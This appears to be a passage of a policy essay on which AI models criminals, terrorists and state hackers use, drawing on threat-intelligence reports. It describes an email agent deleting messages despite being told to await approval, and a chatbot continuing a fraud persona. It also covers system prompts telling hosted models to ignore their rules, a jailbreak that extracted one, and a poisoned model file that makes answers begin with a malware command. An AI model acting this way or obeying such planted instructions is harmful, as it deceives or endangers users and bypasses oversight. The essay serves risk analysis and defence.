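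Keeping the software up to date is a problem too. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory, including passwords for other services and other users' conversations. NewMaxx (2026) reports Cyera's estimate that about 300,000 servers were open to the internet. Ollama had fixed the flaw in February, but the release notes didn't mark the update as a security fix, so many owners had no reason to install it quickly.

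People who download models from strangers can also get malware with them. The researcher Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total, according to the Russian report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). In the campaign he studied most closely, attackers hid a Windows program at the end of a model file whose format is common among repackaged copies. They changed the model's built-in instructions so that every answer began with a command. If the user ran the command, it installed software that stole passwords, recorded keystrokes and took pictures through the webcam. Three other repositories were designed to make AI agents fetch and run a malicious script without asking anyone.

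Five in 3.27 million is a tiny share, and a download does not necessarily cause an infection. Still, someone who trusts a helpful model may well run a command it suggests. Düzgün released a free tool that checks model files for hidden programs and suspicious instructions. A registry could run such a check on every upload without judging anyone's intentions.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 a product manager asked Gemini CLI, Google's free coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The agent failed to create the folder, didn't notice, and destroyed most of the files by overwriting each with the next. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, a free agent program, had started deleting her email although she had told it to wait for her approval. She had to run to her computer to stop it. Both requests were harmless,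 so even the best training in refusing harmful requests would have made no difference. These users needed an agent that followed its instructions and checked whether each step had worked.

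## What do criminals use?

Most criminals who use AI seem to be customers. Some sign up for the same products as everyone else, and others pay a seller who has put a criminal brand on a mainstream model. Few train a model or remove its refusals themselves. That should help the crowding-out strategy, since customers tend to choose whatever is cheap and works. But when a seller switches away from the default model, hundreds of customers can end up using the new one.

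### What runs inside the criminal chatbots

WormGPT, one of the first chatbots made for criminals, appeared in June 2023. Its creator, Morais, told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had run on GPT-J 6B from the start. GPT-J is a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, and it never had any refusal training to remove. Morais also said that anyone who tested WormGPT could see it was no different from other uncensored AI. The service shut down after Brian Krebs, who runs the site, revealed Morais's identity.

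Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* describes forum users who were still skeptical of AI tools and were struggling with the same problems as everyone else. The number of sellers grew anyway. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that the 2024 "Malla" study (short for "malicious applications of language models") examined 212 cases and identified eight underlying models. The services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and produced code for exploiting security flaws, and some of them ran on uncensored models.

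Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions for sale on BreachForums, a criminal forum. One ran on Grok, a hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral (The Record, *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*). Each seller had written a system prompt that told the existing model to ignore its rules, rather than building a new model.

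The sellers had also told the chatbots to keep those system prompts secret. According to CyberScoop, Cato's researcher, Vitaly Simonovich, used a jailbreak of his own to read the first 200 tokens that one of the chatbots processed, and they identified the model as Grok.

Xanthorox's seller advertised it as a custom AI that ran on private machines and could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages by itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, which the seller had connected using free open-source tools. Google was well placed to know because it could see the Gemini accounts, and it disabled those it linked to Xanthorox. It concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones instead.

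In August 2026, researchers at ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, reached a similar conclusion about a service named Kriminal. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that the site's code named Grok as its main engine. The chatbot also called itself Grok 4 when the researchers asked it to drop its criminal persona. The code is the better evidence, because language models sometimes misidentify themselves. SC Media's *Kriminal AI service bypasses guardrails by renting legitimate AI models* reports that Kriminal also rents Claude, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

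Luciferus may be different. A seller using the name Optimus_Prime advertised it on the Exploit forum the same month, claiming to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) reports that Sophos judged, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Alibaba's Qwen. That is still more plausible than the seller's claim. The service does seem to answer criminal requests. When Sophos asked for simple malware to control someone else's computer, the cheapest plan supplied source code, which Sophos did not run, and an explanation in Russian.

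Sellers' descriptions are weak evidence of which models their tools use. The seller of DIG AI, an uncensored assistant on the dark web, says it is based on "ChatGPT Turbo", according to Help Net Security's *DIG AI*. He might be telling the truth or just using a famous name.

### How much crime depends on stripped models?

Only a small part of the evidence in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* connects the uncensored models it found to criminals.

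The researchers could not install and question hundreds of thousands of models, so they relied on information about the models and datasets each one came from. They mapped these links in a graph of 17,104 models on Hugging Face. They started with 1,218 models they had labeled as uncensored and 171 labeled datasets, then used a learning algorithm to extend the labels to related models. For example, the description of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B does not mention whether it has safeguards, but its maker had trained it on a dataset known to contain harmful material, so the algorithm could infer that it was uncensored. In a test, the model answered about 93 percent of harmful requests.

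The researchers checked 84 of the 11,598 models at random, and all 84 were uncensored. With a sample of that size, the error rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent, or some 400 models, but that would hardly change the result.

The link to crime is weaker. The study counts erotic role-play and erotic storytelling as cybercriminal activities, along with hacking and writing malicious code. Some of the role-play involved children, but much of the rest is legal for adults in many countries. The researchers found 229 applications on GitHub that used these models, and most just offered uncensored chat. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums.

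There were only thirty-two listings, but in them experienced forum users were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and giving them the scripts to do it. Ollama's catalog also includes uncensored models, as Cisco Talos points out, so a criminal with modest technical skill doesn't need a seller. Those who still pay presumably value the convenience or don't know how little the seller has done.

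### Criminals on ordinary products

Other criminals use mainstream products directly instead of through criminal-branded services. In late 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a phishing kit that imitated a large cryptocurrency exchange to steal customers' login details. Its makers had probably built it with Lovable AI, a legitimate tool that turns a written description into a working website, and had left the kit's images on Lovable's servers. Other criminals got ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to write instructions for fixing common computer problems, with a malicious command hidden among the steps. They shared the chats through the products' public links and bought advertisements to attract victims.

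Google also found malware that used Gemini to write part of its code while the malware was running. The prompt requested a short program that downloads a file and opens it. Google observes that this request would probably not seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from. Even a model that refused every request that seemed malicious would probably answer it.

The fullest account of such misuse is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The people involved, including state agencies as well as criminals, used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may have kept criminals on the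 weaker models, but the company can only report what it detects. It also chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

Several of the hackers were probably affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same hacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

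Some affiliates also stole their victims' API keys, which let a program use a hosted model and charge it to the key's owner. One affiliate kept using a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A lone activist used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign against European political parties, with a program that switched from one key to the next. These attackers could therefore use the best hosted models for free. The stolen keys also hid their requests among the owners' ordinary ones, which makes account bans much less effective.

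A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. They later tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, and attacked about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days. They were seeking access to an unreleased version of Claude and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. They evidently did not want a stripped model, though one would have been far easier to obtain.

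The main fraud case needed no jailbreak. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised human company but relied mostly on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio hired real people for video calls and used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude complied in effectively every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

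Better refusal training would have done little to prevent this fraud, because each conversation looked harmless by itself. Anthropic could discover it only by looking at the whole operation, which it could not have done if the studio had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarizes Anthropic's main conclusion that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state hackers once had over lone criminals. That may be too strong, since Anthropic also writes that the attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that a human directed every step of several of the most serious ones. AI seems mainly to have let one person do the work of a team.

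### How risk was spread across 832 accounts

A larger sample gives a better idea of ordinary criminal use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hacking methods. About 80 percent of them had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

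Most of these people wanted help preparing an attack. Two-thirds used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

Guru and colleagues scored every account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat posed by the person, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other method was as good a sign of high risk.

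A person's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of methods they used predicted the score about as poorly. These results fit the idea that a good model can help even unskilled criminals, though the ratings came from the company whose model the criminals had used.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues think criminals were asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

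These scores can't be used for *h*, the harm per person in the earlier calculation, and they don't show that dangerous criminals are only slightly worse than average ones. They stop at 100 and add up ratings instead of measuring losses, so someone who steals a thousand times as much as another person might score only twice as high. The scores were designed to help defenders decide which accounts to look at first, and the researchers warn that they don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

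The sample includes only people who stayed with Claude and got caught, so it shows that many criminals use a leading hosted model despite its safeguards, but not what share of all criminals do.

### Sexual images of children

People who make sexual images of children have little reason to switch to a safer and more capable free model. Their most common tools, which Casper and colleagues identified as altered open image models, already produce pictures realistic enough for this purpose. These offenders also have a much stronger reason to keep an old model than the hobbyists who stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

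Filtering the training data is also less promising here than for specialist knowledge such as virology. A model that can draw children and naked adults may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. A developer can leave out one of those subjects, but that affects only people who use the new model.

Some offenders use hosted services instead of altering a model themselves. According to DCOD's *DIG AI* (2026), investigators confirmed that the service can produce explicit images and videos of children, either entirely invented or made from photographs of real minors. DCOD is a cybersecurity site that relays other outlets' reporting, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test.

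It also reports that minors make some of these images, for example to harass or extort someone with a fake nude. A safe default is more likely to stop them, because a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may use whatever app comes up first and give up if it refuses. In an experiment, AI Forensics put a convenient tool on Hugging Face and recorded requests of this sort within a week. Removing such tools from popular sites and making the safe ones refuse could therefore prevent some abuse, though it would barely affect committed offenders. Several countries have also made synthetic abuse images illegal, which gives people a reason not to make them whichever model they have.

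### Can one seller undo the default for everyone else?

A hopeful reading of the evidence on hacking and fraud is that criminals like capable, convenient products, and the best of these run on computers where the provider can catch misuse. Bans then make criminals' work harder, because they have to find new accounts, steal keys or pay a reseller.

The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one such reseller, which the security company Okta investigated. Poison Claude opens accounts that come with free credits and sells access to them at 5 to 15 percent of the official price. A configuration error let Okta see that the service had 881 users. Many of them may have just wanted a bargain, but they accepted drawbacks, since the operator can read everything they write and might secretly give them a cheaper model.

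Another group's customers thought they were buying discounted Claude, but Anthropic found that the group sent their requests to a different model, stole their Anthropic login details and sold these to other resellers. Criminals who lose their accounts therefore have to buy access in a market where some sellers steal from their customers.

Still, the prices are low. Luciferus's forum advertisement lists plans for $35, $55 and $75 a month, and its website has plans from $22. The newer versions of WormGPT cost between €60 and €100 a month. A year of Luciferus's $75 plan costs $900, while GTG-50020 hoped to get at least $1.5 million from a single theft. These prices might put off someone who only wanted to try a small fraud, but not a criminal who expected to make a living from it.

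The less hopeful reading is that those payments spare buyers the work of finding or making an unrestricted model. A seller has to do that work only once, and then every buyer can use the model with no more skill than ChatGPT requires. If a seller is easy to find, one person's work can lower *k*, the share of people who keep the default, for a whole class of users. Kriminal claims on its own website to have more than 2,300 active users. That may be false, but a few services of that size would be enough to supply thousands of people.

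Whether a seller can do this depends on where the model runs. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could look for the criminals' system prompts and cancel their API keys, although he expected the sellers to keep coming back. He saw no similar remedy for Mixtral, because sellers can run it on their own machines. Kriminal depends on companies that could cut it off, but each sees only its own part of the service, so it is harder to shut down than a service that runs on xAI's model.

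When a seller relies on a hosted model, the provider can interrupt the service for every customer at once by acting against the seller's accounts. Google's action against Xanthorox's accounts would have done this, at least where the service depended on Gemini. A seller running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed has no such account to lose. Help Net Security gives this independence from a provider as a reason for preferring services like Luciferus, since a jailbroken ChatGPT or Claude regains its restrictions when the provider fixes the flaw.

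A hosted default would therefore hinder sellers, whereas a leading open-weight default would give them a better model to strip of its safeguards and sell. A better model matters more for break-ins like those of the ShinyHunters affiliates, who were using Claude even though free alternatives existed, than for phishing and simple fraud. Those mainly require convincing messages, which older free models can probably write well enough.

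Criminals may not need Claude for much longer. If UK AISI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is right, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking in June 2026 as the best closed models were around when Anthropic's reporting period began. Free attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which some of the criminals in Anthropic's report already used, can supply much of the other software needed. A seller could combine the model with a framework and charge a monthly fee. But criminals with stolen keys can use Claude for free without running a server, so they have little reason to switch until companies protect their keys better.

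## What do terrorist groups and lone attackers use?

In the publicly known cases, terrorists and lone attackers have mostly used ordinary hosted chatbots, especially ChatGPT. This is better for the crowding-out strategy than one might expect, because it suggests that many would-be attackers use the default models. But ordinary chatbots still answer a good share of dangerous requests, and someone who ran a model at home with its safeguards removed would be much less likely to appear among the known cases.

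### What groups do with AI

Groups and individuals tend to use AI for different purposes. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that the Islamic State (IS) and the Nigerian group Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning, designing explosives and fixing weapons. Individuals have used chatbots for attack fantasies, manifestos and practical help.

Terrorist groups and their supporters first used AI for propaganda. According to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, IS supporters began making pictures with AI around 2023. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Others then argued about whether Muslims could use tools trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos, supporters blurred the presenter's face, apparently because of a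 religious prohibition on creating lifelike beings.

In June 2025, IS's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called the use of AI a personal religious duty in its magazine, then withdrew the claim. It warned readers about privacy and suggested asking chatbots for business ideas such as modest fashion, but did not discuss using them to plan attacks. The branch seemed to favor a mainstream product, the chatbot built into the Brave web browser, because of its privacy and not because it would help with violence.

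Evidence about attack planning is thinner, partly because much of the research has concerned propaganda and other online uses, as an article excerpted in Small Wars Journal notes. In the Breaking Defense opinion piece *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies writes that IS gives in-person training in AI. He adds that its operatives have asked AI for help with homemade bombs and with remote-controlled vehicles to deliver them.

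DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) cites two analysts who saw supporters of IS and of right-wing extremist groups trading advice and prompts online and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The analysts work for Moonshot, an American organization that counters online threats, not for the Chinese developer of Kimi. The people who share subscriptions either think ChatGPT is better than a free model with its safeguards removed or don't know that they could have one.

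Some terrorists and their supporters seem interested in models that nobody can monitor. In April 2026 Broekaert and Clarke searched IS's main chat server for mentions of open models. One user recommended running a chatbot locally because it wouldn't pass questions to OpenAI or another company that might report them to the authorities. The same user knew that some of these models refuse questions about bombs. Another claimed to have used a local model to write "flawless" code. Researchers who study drones think that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may already use open models to help modify its aircraft, though Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence. In the chats they read, serious ideas for attacks were more common than signs that anyone had carried them out.

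A claim recorded in January 2026 shows how weak such evidence can be. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* describes a user in a pro-IS chat room who posted what looked like a conversation with a service called Uncensored AI. The user had asked how much explosive it would take to destroy a well-known building. Part of the answer said that nobody could make the necessary amount of that explosive. The user claimed that the paid version, which can be bought with cryptocurrency, would explain how to make any explosive on demand. The Counter Extremism Project asked the free version for step-by-step instructions and did not get them.

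That test doesn't refute the claim, because it didn't cover the paid version. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, who may have been boasting or advertising. Even if the claim is true, the service might be an ordinary model with a special prompt, like many of the chatbots sold to criminals. We can conclude only that somebody in the chat room wanted such a tool and thought, or said, that it was for sale.

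### What lone attackers use

By July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a watchdog supported by the United Nations' counterterrorism directorate, had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. They include mass violence with no terrorist motive, and AI did not necessarily help cause the deaths.

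The strongest individual cases involve explosives. Police described the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known use of ChatGPT to help build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense. Indian investigators say that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi that November used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington research center, adds that the suspect had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, so he is hard to classify as either a lone attacker or part of a group.

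Other attackers used chatbots mainly to write or to fantasize, or left no clear record of what the chatbots gave them. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* recounts that a 16-year-old allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan before he stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. DW identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT. In Vienna, police arrested an 18-year-old IS sympathizer whose ChatGPT logs were full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but Broekaert and Clarke note that investigators found no imminent plot. GNET reports that a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York said he had "used AI" to make it, but does not name the product.

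Court cases leave similar gaps in the evidence. Israeli prosecutors allege that the person who attempted a stabbing at a police station in Tira in March 2025 had asked ChatGPT about possible attacks. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), nothing published shows what ChatGPT answered or whether the answer helped. French investigators accuse a man of using ChatGPT to research bombs for attacks on the Louvre and on Jews in Paris (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1625*). He denies planning an attack and says he was curious.

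The 18-year-old who carried out the school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 also used ChatGPT, which brings the total to eight cases. The tool was ChatGPT in seven of them and unidentified in the eighth. None of these accounts mentions a stripped model. In the earlier example, only a tenth of the most dangerous people keep the default. That share may therefore be too low for lone attackers, many of whom seem to use whatever is already on their phones.

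But these cases are not a sound basis for estimating *k*. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, so it would lead the list even if attackers chose chatbots the same way as everyone else. OpenAI also holds records that investigators can request. Someone who plans an attack with a model running on a laptop leaves evidence only on that laptop, and the police may not find it or recognize it.

A hosted default can flag conversations as well as refuse requests, and the British Columbia case is the clearest example. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations, but Broekaert and Clarke write that the company did not act on them properly. The province plans to sue OpenAI for failing to report the conversations. In April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a feature that would offer OpenAI's users help from a person or a chatbot if they showed signs of radicalization. An equally cautious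 open-weight default would still refuse requests if a developer used it to replace ChatGPT, but it would not provide these warnings, some of which a more alert company might have acted on.

### How much would a better tool matter?

Many terrorism scholars expect AI to change terrorism less than the headlines suggest. CSIS explains that terrorist groups are conservative about weapons because a failed experiment wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may expose its network. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the last decade. When groups innovate, they often find a new use for something ordinary. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a cheap pocket timer sold to remind drivers about parking meters.

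Broekaert and Clarke explain such choices with Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent groups tend to pick technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and available off the shelf. Groups also need time to learn. IS improved its car bombs in Iraq and Syria by trial and error, but the bombs got worse toward the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017 because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Those engineers had learned from practice, and a chatbot is much better at passing on written knowledge than knowledge of that kind.

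Forecasts of high-tech terrorism also have a poor record. President Obama warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to launch cyberattacks, but nobody has since confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. In some of the countries with the worst terrorism, few people have the internet access to use a chatbot. In Chad, for example, only 13 percent of people were online in 2025.

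Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts most of the skeptics' argument but sees it as a reason to worry more about stripped models. If terrorists want tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, he replies, then a stripped free model on a private computer is close to ideal. It needs no account, keeps no logs for a company to read, and has no provider who could cut the user off.

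Hadley is right about secrecy, which matters more to a terrorist than to almost any other user. Groups normally have to choose between staying hidden and working efficiently, because the police may notice any message to a colleague or an expert. A local model gives advice without the group having to contact anyone. He is less convincing on the other criteria. A stripped model small enough for a home computer is cheap and fairly simple to run, but weaker than ChatGPT, while the largest free models are neither cheap nor simple to run. Opening an app is easier than running either kind. A stripped model may also give wrong advice that sounds certain, and a novice bomb-maker has no safe way to check it.

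Attackers who don't need precision can make do with less sophisticated open models, according to the counterterrorism specialist Brian Fishman, whom Broekaert and Clarke cite. Broekaert and Clarke also call it almost certain that more IS-inspired attackers will ask chatbots for personal advice. But they see little in the chats so far to suggest that supporters use AI very differently from other people, who mostly want it to turn complicated material into steps they can follow.

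Brobst thinks that this kind of help could kill a lot of people. He compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed 5, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. The Boston bombers followed instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. The Oklahoma City bombers also had manuals, but they had military training too, which weakens the comparison because such experience is hard to get from a chatbot. CSIS adds that many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or can't manage the logistics. It expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent.

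Some of the help that Brobst describes would be hard for any safeguard to prevent. In one of his scenarios, militants capture a Russian machine gun and use AI to translate the manual. He wants developers to refuse such translations. A hosted provider might be able to do that, but translation is an ordinary skill that older free models already have. The militants would need to remove such a model's safeguards only if it recognized the manual and refused.

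### How often does an unaltered model help?

The case for a safe default assumes that people who keep the default will not get dangerous help. Tech Against Terrorism tested that assumption with a benchmark it launched at the United Nations in July 2026. Testers sent 27 models requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The requests came in three versions, in which the user wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The testers asked each question once and used no jailbreaks.

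The models complied with 17 percent of the requests when the user announced a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. Two of the 27 models, which the testers had downloaded from public sites, had already been stripped of their safeguards. These two complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

The overall figures seem to include the two stripped models, which would overstate how often the others comply. If each model received the same number of requests and the stripped ones complied at the same rate whatever the stated purpose, the 25 unaltered models complied with about 11 percent of openly harmful requests and 38 percent of those presented as research. So a would-be attacker who uses an unaltered model can more than triple the chance of an answer by falsely claiming to do research. Switching to a stripped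 model raises the chance to at least 89 percent, but takes more effort than lying about the purpose.

This weakens the idea that most use is safe once most people have the default. The invented example assumed that safeguards prevent 80 percent of the harm by people who keep the default. The safeguards probably prevent much less if the model helps anyone who claims to be a researcher with more than a third of requests on the first try.

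Refusal rates also varied by subject. DW reports that the models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of the requests on avoiding detection and on using AI agents for planning. In 15 percent of all responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

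The testers judged that about a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what a competent person could find through a search engine. Some of this help could be slight, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organization's list. But a real user could ask follow-up questions or try again after a refusal, which would raise compliance. Tech Against Terrorism both built and graded the test, and it offers to work with developers on safeguards, so it has some interest in finding a problem.

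Another investigation supports the same conclusion. In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violent attacks and tested the free default versions of ten popular chatbots. Eight gave practical help, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). All ten still had their built-in safeguards and ran on their providers' servers.

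Developers can at least make their models better at refusing. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the benchmark, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind, so a free model can refuse terrorists about as well as a closed one until someone removes its safeguards. Requests that claim a research purpose are harder to handle because some of those claims are true. A hosted service could check users' identities before answering. An open-weight model can't, so it has to accept all such claims or reject them all, and rejecting them all gives honest researchers a reason to use another model.

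### Mass-casualty weapons

Few terrorists have seriously tried to cause mass deaths with disease or poison. One reason, according to CSIS, is that even very violent groups usually have supporters whom an epidemic would also kill. CSIS worries more about cults and nihilists who want society to collapse. Another reason is that such attacks are difficult. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed that it could use them effectively.

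Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, got further. It recruited many scientists and engineers, had plenty of money, and spent years making its own weapons. Its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. The anthrax was a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. But the cult also made the nerve gas sarin, which killed 13 or 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, depending on whether the count includes a victim who died many years later. The attack killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped, and fewer than many ordinary bombs have.

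Aum had no chatbot, and how much a good one would have helped is debatable. With one, the cult might have learned that its anthrax was the wrong kind. A chatbot would have been less help with producing and spreading an agent, which takes equipment and hands-on experience.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can now give detailed advice on biological weapons. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses a New York Times report in which biosecurity experts tested public chatbots. The chatbots made strikingly detailed suggestions about how to obtain genetic material, assemble dangerous pathogens and release them in public. Experts can judge well whether a plan makes sense on paper, but their tests can't show whether a beginner could carry it out.

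A randomized trial by Hong and others, published in February 2026, came closer to answering that. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages represent four people and five people.

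Most people in both groups failed, so AI did not make novices competent at virology. But nine successes are too few to show how much AI helps. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI having nearly doubled the completion rate. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025. Later models are considerably more capable, but no one seems to have published a similar trial with models from 2026.

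Researchers therefore have to reason about these attacks before the evidence exists. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen. Events could prove these predictions wrong, which isn't true of most earlier warnings about terrorism and technology. Including distributors is sensible, because even a careful developer can't control who hosts a copy of its model with the safeguards removed.

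A safe default could most easily restrain novices working alone. But if the trial is a fair guide, mid-2025 models added little to what novices could do in a laboratory, so refusals could not have prevented much harm from them. A group like Aum might gain more from a model, because its members could act on the advice, but it would also have the money and the scientists to retrain a free model on whatever the developer had left out.

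## What do state programs use?

State programs mostly use models that other people built, even though some states could train their own. The people in the known cases include spies, municipal police, university scientists, contractors and students, and few of them could order a training run. They choose among the same hosted and free models as everyone else.

### Hosted American models, country by country

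The best evidence comes from the companies that run these models. Google Threat Intelligence Group covered the last months of 2025 in a February 2026 report and published another in May. Anthropic's September report adds many more cases. None of these reports shows what share of state programs' work runs on American models.

Chinese hacking groups, identified by security researchers' labels, appear most often in Google's reports. APT31 claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool, then had Gemini analyze possible ways into specific American targets. UNC795 consulted Gemini about its code several days a week, though Gemini refused to build anything that broke Google's rules. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported that APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices that hide where an attack comes from.

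Anthropic's Chinese cases mainly involve surveillance and weapons. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code to track politically sensitive incidents and write daily reports. A local state security bureau wrote a manual that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur units of the Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Another user, linked to the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), built software for deciding which air defenses to suppress first and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

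Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the person to respond. In May, the only Iranian use Google reported was for propaganda. Anthropic found much more, and banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to build a Firefox extension that looked like a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users. The other claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. A separate Iranian account compiled handbooks for targeting American naval forces, using public photographs, ship transponders and satellite images.

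Only Google's reports mention North Korea. UNC2970, whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries at defense companies. APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this gave APT45 a larger stock of working attacks than it could practically have managed without AI.

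Google's February report mentions Russian use of Gemini only for propaganda. The May report adds two pieces of malware used against Ukrainian organizations. Their makers had padded them with harmless AI-written code to disguise their purpose, and one checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google does not name the model that wrote the padding. Anthropic found staff of Russian state media using Claude to edit copy, and it also found a large espionage operation.

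Many of these users went to some trouble to reach a hosted model. Anthropic does not serve China, Russia or Iran, so they got access through foreign phone numbers, servers rented abroad or resellers. The Chinese group UNC5673 used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. A free model would have required none of this, which suggests they thought the hosted models were better.

### A Russian espionage operation

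Anthropic calls the espionage operation GTG-20006. It says its evidence is consistent with public reports linking the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

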